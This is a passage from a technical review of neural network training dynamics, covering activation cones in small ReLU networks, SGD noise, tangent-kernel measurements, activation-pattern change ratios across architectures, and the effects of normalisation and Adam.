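The first holds because one step lowers b by less than 2η. The condition becomes stricter as the starting weights shrink. At w = 0.001 it allows a learning rate of at most 0.0005, so small starting weights make the boundary easier to cross in a single step here.

Trajectories that stay in the cone do not keep their starting direction. With a constant learning rate η, the vector (|w|, b, g) tends to the direction (2, 0, −1) on every such trajectory, and the loss falls like 5/(ηt) after t steps. During training, b can fluctuate around zero, which switches both neurons on and off at the middle point.

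The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. For example, starting from w = 0.2, b = 0.1 and g = −0.1, a very large constant learning rate makes the loss spike after the first update and become exponentially small after the second, while the parameters stay in the cone. The guarantee is narrower with momentum: at momentum 0.9 without weight decay, it is proven only for learning rates up to about 0.0026, and only if training starts with zero velocity and 2g ≤ |w| + b. Weight decay lowers this limit further.

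The guarantee also relies on the two neurons sharing w. If each has its own input weight, even gradient flow can leave the active cone from some starting points. In this case, Nguyen and colleagues prove only that gradient descent stays in a region around the final direction.

They also trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to tell the digits 3 and 5 apart. Of 30 runs, 23 fitted the data and then stayed within cones that contain a perfect classifier. The other seven ended with every hidden neuron inactive. Activation patterns were still changing late in training.

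### Random batches

Stochastic gradient descent adds noise to each step, because a batch only estimates the full gradient. When the weights are near zero, each example's gradient contains the same small factors as the average gradient, so the noise also shrinks with the weights.

Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, model training as gradient flow plus noise that depends on the current weights. Their networks have no ReLUs, and the task consists of several input-output patterns of different strengths. The noise mainly affects how long each transition takes and doesn't change the order of learning, which starts with the strongest pattern. In a run with six layers and five patterns, stochastic gradient descent learned the patterns in the same order as full gradient descent but more slowly.

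The noise along each pattern peaks before the network has fully learned that pattern. If the labels are noise-free, the noise then fades to zero and the weights settle at the gradient-flow solution. If the labels are noisy, the weights keep fluctuating. The theory assumes balanced weights that already line up with the patterns, so it does not describe how noise affects the way neurons turn. Experiments without these assumptions agreed qualitatively with the theory.

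*SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* does cover neurons that turn. Its proof groups the one-example updates into blocks long enough to average out the noise but short enough that the weights hardly move within them. This requires a very small learning rate. For 20 inputs, 16 neurons, λ = 0.01 and a target of length 1, the theorem's formulas give a learning rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 25 million steps, ignoring constants. In the experiment with 1,000 neurons described earlier, alignment took only a few thousand steps.

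### Measurements on trained networks

In *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained the image classifiers LeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. They tracked the tangent kernel, measuring the distance between two kernel matrices as one minus their cosine similarity. The kernel changed rapidly for about 2,000 iterations. It kept changing after that, but its distance from a reference kernel taken at iteration 2,000 or later rose and then levelled off. Zhou and colleagues call this confinement the cone effect.

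The cone here is a region of kernel matrices, unrelated to activation cones. The study does not measure how far any neuron's direction turns. Its results bear more closely on whether the weights move little relative to their size, since an almost constant kernel is a sign of lazy training. But its reference points come well after the start of training, so a network can show the cone effect after moving far from its initial weights.

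To test whether the later changes matter, Zhou and colleagues switched to linearised training partway through runs of 10,000 iterations. Switching later generally gave better test performance, especially after iteration 2,000, so the later phase is not lazy. They also give a counterexample in which the kernel keeps changing and the two phases do not appear.

In *Regime Change Hypothesis*, Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026) tracked activation patterns while training 18 combinations of model and data set: four with fully connected networks, seven with convolutional networks and seven with transformers. After each batch they recorded the average size of the weight update and, on a fixed set of validation examples, the fraction of ReLUs that had switched on or off. They smoothed both curves, rescaled them to a common range and averaged each over training. If the weight average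 divided by the activation average is above 1, activation changes died down earlier than weight updates, relative to their own ranges.

| Group | Combinations | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 4 | 1.0 |
| Convolutional | 7 | 2.5 |
| Transformer | 7 | 6.8 |
| All | 18 | 3.9 |

The fully connected networks, which most resemble those in the theorems, show almost no effect. Their ratios run from 0.71 on MNIST to 1.23. Four transformers, with ratios between 7 and 12, account for more than half of the total.

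The optimizer may explain part of this. Adam and AdamW divide each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size, so updates can stay large even when gradients shrink. The ratio averages 4.9 across the 12 combinations trained with Adam or AdamW and 1.8 across the six trained with stochastic gradient descent. However, every transformer used AdamW, so these data cannot separate the effect of the optimizer from that of the architecture.

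This study is relevant to whether neurons stay in an activation cone, but it compares activation patterns between consecutive batches, not with the initial pattern. If 0.01% of the ReLUs switched after each batch, up to half could differ from their initial state after 5,000 batches. The networks also used default starting weights, not very small ones. The results suggest that patterns often change more slowly later in training, but not that neurons remain in the cones where they started.

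### Attention, normalisation and adaptive optimisers

None of the theorems in this section covers attention, normalisation layers or adaptive optimisers such as Adam, and the last two change the role of the initial scale directly.

Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input to a fixed variance, so multiplying the neuron's input weights w by a positive number leaves the output unchanged. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to w, and its size is proportional to 1/‖w‖. Under gradient flow, w then turns at a rate proportional to 1/‖w‖², as in the earlier scheme where the output weights adapt infinitely fast.

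With Adam, the weights spend much less time near zero. Its first step moves each weight by about the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient, unless the gradient is close to the small constant (usually 10⁻⁸) that Adam adds to avoid dividing by zero. If the weights and the learning rate are both about 0.001, a single step can change each weight by as much as its initial size, which is enough to turn a neuron through a large angle.

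The evidence on attention comes from experiments and simplified models. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* cites reports of step-like loss curves in vision transformers as the initial scale varies, and of near-stationary stages in linear attention. Pérez-Corral and colleagues monitored only the ReLU blocks of their transformers and replaced any other activation functions in those blocks with ReLUs, so their ratios do not show what the attention layers did or how transformers with the usual smooth activations behave.
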